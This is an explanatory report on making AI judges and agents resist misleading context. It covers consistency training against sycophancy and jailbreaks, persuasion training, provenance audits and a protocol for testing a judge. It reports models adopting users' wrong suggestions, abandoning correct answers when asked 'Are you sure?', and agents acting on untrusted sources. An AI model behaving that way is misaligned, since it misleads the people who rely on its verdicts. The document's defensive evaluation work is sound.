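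Much of the improvement may come from simply asking the model to revise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on questions about race fell from 6.0 points to 1.0 with a plain request to revise and to 0.8 with the full method. On disability, it fell from 12.3 points to 2.1 with the plain request and to 0.2 with the full method. On gender, the plain request widened the gap from 3.9 points to 5.1, while the full method narrowed it to 2.5.

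Because "unknown" was always the correct answer in this set, a model that always answered "unknown" would show no bias and no gap. So the result can't show whether the revised model still gives a definite answer when the evidence supports one. Lim and colleagues also tested requests for harmful content and yes-or-no decisions, and the method generally narrowed the gap there too. A judge of security plans would need a further test on plans that deserve a clear yes or no.

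### Training for the same answer

Developers with access to a model's weights can train it to ignore a cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had models answer questions without any hint from the user. They then added a remark such as "I like answer A" and trained each model to give its own earlier answer anyway. With y for that answer and x for the prompt containing the remark, training minimises:

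loss = −log p(y | x)

One method trains the model with a loss that is smallest when the model is certain to repeat its original answer despite the remark. A second method trains the model's internal activity at the words after the remark to match what it would have been without the remark.

In an initial experiment, copying activity from the prompt without the remark into every layer of Gemma 2 2B raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying it into a single middle layer raised the share to 65%.

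Both training methods made several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a wrong answer that the user suggested, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Using the model's own answers as the target worked better than using those from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to lower the newer models' performance to its level.

The user's suggestion was always wrong in both the training examples and the sycophancy test. A model that ignored every suggestion would score perfectly, so the results don't show whether the trained models could still accept a correction. The method also preserves the model's original answer, including its mistakes. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

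To train an AI judge this way, a developer would first have to decide which differences between prompts should not change its verdict. That is easy for two accurate notes attached to the same complete plan, but much harder for a selective summary, because the judge has no complete version to learn the right verdict from.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* trains on both kinds of case. Two small models discuss a trivia question, and the researchers generate several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earns one point if its answer is correct, plus a point for every correct answer further along that branch of the conversation. Training then makes the model favour higher-scoring replies, some of which hold firm and some of which give way. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* gives these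 results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | False claims adopted after persuasion | Accuracy before / after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% / 40.1% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% / 43.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% / 55.7% |
| Resist and accept | 22.7% | 73.2% / 73.4% |

Training models only to resist persuasion gave the best protection against false claims, but their accuracy was poor even before anyone objected and varied greatly across three training runs. Measuring only the change after an objection would have made this approach look nearly perfect. On a test split equally between helpful and harmful persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

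The balanced models mostly decided by comparing how plausible they found their own answer and the proposed one, rather than by how confident the other speaker sounded. This rule is sensible if the model judges plausibility well. On an open task, that judgment may be what a correction needs to change. There is also no answer key to build the training data from.

### Checking which source decided an action

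An AI agent can take the right action while relying on a source it should ignore. In one test, a traveller had authorised two bags, but an old record showed a preference for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the current authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old record, so the authorisation had been masking the old record's influence.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes an audit for such cases. An organisation first specifies which sources may determine each part of an action, such as the recipient of an email. The auditors then give the agent the same statement twice, once labelled as from a trusted source and once as from an untrusted one, and compare its actions.

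Across 450 tasks, whether a statement was labeled trusted or untrusted changed 5.4% of decisions when the statement competed with the correct action and 1.7% when it supported it. An agent *should* give an untrusted statement less weight, so these aren't failure rates. With competing statements, switching the label from trusted to untrusted changed 4.0% of decisions from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

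Telling the agents in the prompt which sources had authority reduced errors from 14.9% to 9.5% when a competing statement came from an untrusted source. The benefit ranged from 18.1 percentage points for a Mistral model to no clear gain for a DeepSeek model. Errors also fell when the competing statement came from a trusted source, so part of the benefit may have come from the agents reading the task more carefully.

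The audit needs at least two runs per decision, and it detects improper influence but doesn't block it. Someone also has to write and apply the rules. Three outside annotators independently labelled a sample of the evidence, and their consensus matched the researchers' labels only 78.9% of the time. Even a perfect rule would cover only who may decide, so an authorised source could still give a slanted account.

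### Covering every option first

An agent can't correct for evidence it never collects. The coverage rule proposed by bigsnarfdude would make agents try every known option before refining any, so they would collect some of the evidence they might otherwise miss. The steering agent that changed course after a surprising result found it only because it happened to run a check in the discouraged region, and the rule would make such checks routine.

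The number of attempts matters as much as the requirement to make them. If 30% of the settings in a region work and an agent tries them at random, a single attempt fails 70% of the time, and that failure seems to confirm a warning that the region is useless. Five attempts all fail 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten all fail 3% of the time. An agent biased against the region could also satisfy the rule by choosing settings it predicts will fail, so a program should choose some of the settings.

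The extra effort depends on how much work each attempt takes. Ten extra runs of a solver that finishes in under a second take almost no time, while ten thorough searches in each branch of a scientific literature could use most of a research budget. Some of that effort will go to options that really are hopeless. If no complete list of options exists, an agent that writes its own may leave out the one someone persuaded it to ignore.

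### When does protection pay?

Every remedy that weakens the influence of misleading context can also weaken the influence of useful context. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the context misleads, L the loss when it is sound, and s the share of cases in which it misleads. The remedy raises accuracy overall if:

s × G > (1 − s) × L, or s > L / (G + L)

The results of Liu and Gao give rough values for flawed functions:

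| Remedy and model | Gain with false assurances | Loss with true notes | Share of false assurances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check, deepseek-chat | 12 points | About 0 | Any |
| Separate check, qwen-plus | 6 points | 5 points | Over 45% |
| Assurances removed, deepseek-chat | About 0 | 10 points | Never worthwhile |

Neither figure for qwen-plus is statistically distinguishable from zero, and deepseek-chat's zero loss in the first row is an average over flawed and repaired functions. Still, the comparison shows why an organisation needs to know how often its context is wrong. If a tool gives false assurances in 5% of cases, a remedy with qwen-plus's estimated gain and loss would do more harm than good.

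### Testing one's own judge

A reader can test a judge with a few hundred items and a spreadsheet:

1. Collect 200 items, including difficult ones, and make sure the right verdict is known. For security plans, take 100 sound plans and 100 from which an expert has removed an essential repair.
2. For each item, write a neutral note, a favourable note and an unfavourable note of similar length. Have someone confirm that all three are true, or the test will measure resistance to lies.
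3. Before running anything, write down which comparison matters and how large an effect would be unacceptable.
4. Run the plain prompt twice and each note once, which takes 1,000 calls. Start a new conversation each time so that the judge can't see its earlier verdicts.
5. Compare every verdict with the one from the first plain run.

Suppose the results for the favourable note, using invented numbers, are as follows.

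| Compared with the first plain run | Verdicts changed, of 200 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt repeated | 12 | 6% |
| Neutral note | 20 | 10% |
| Favourable note | 36 | 18% |

The favourable note changed verdicts 12 percentage points more often than repetition did, but only 8 points more often than the neutral note. The 8-point difference is a better measure of the slant's effect. Liu and Gao abandoned one analysis of flips partly because harmless changes to the prompt caused flips at similar rates.

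The confidence interval depends on which items changed. Let b be the number that changed only under the favourable note, c the number that changed only under the neutral note, and n the number of items:

excess = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √( [(b + c)/n − excess²] / n )

If 12 items changed under both notes, b is 24 and c is 8. The excess is 0.08 and the margin is 0.054, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 percentage points. The slant probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain. n must count items, not calls. Kapetanovic and colleagues called each judge 400 times per text and condition, but based their margins of error on the 20 texts, because repeating calls on the same text doesn't measure how the judge would treat a different one.

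The answer key then shows what kind of change took place. Suppose the judge rejected 80 flawed plans and 20 sound ones in the first plain run, and 65 flawed and 11 sound with the favourable note. Discrimination, the gap between the two rejection rates, fell from 60 points to 54, so most of the change was a threshold shift. If three plans in each group flipped from accepted to rejected, the margin of error on that 6-point fall is about 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 1,000 plans, so a test large enough to detect flips may be far too small to detect a loss of discrimination.

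Anyone who then tries several remedies should use these items to choose one and test it once on new items, including some where the context is accurate and useful. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions for documenting a judge, including which prompts the developers tried, whether they changed the criteria after tuning and why they stopped. With those answers, readers can tell whether a reported improvement was the only attempt or the best of many.
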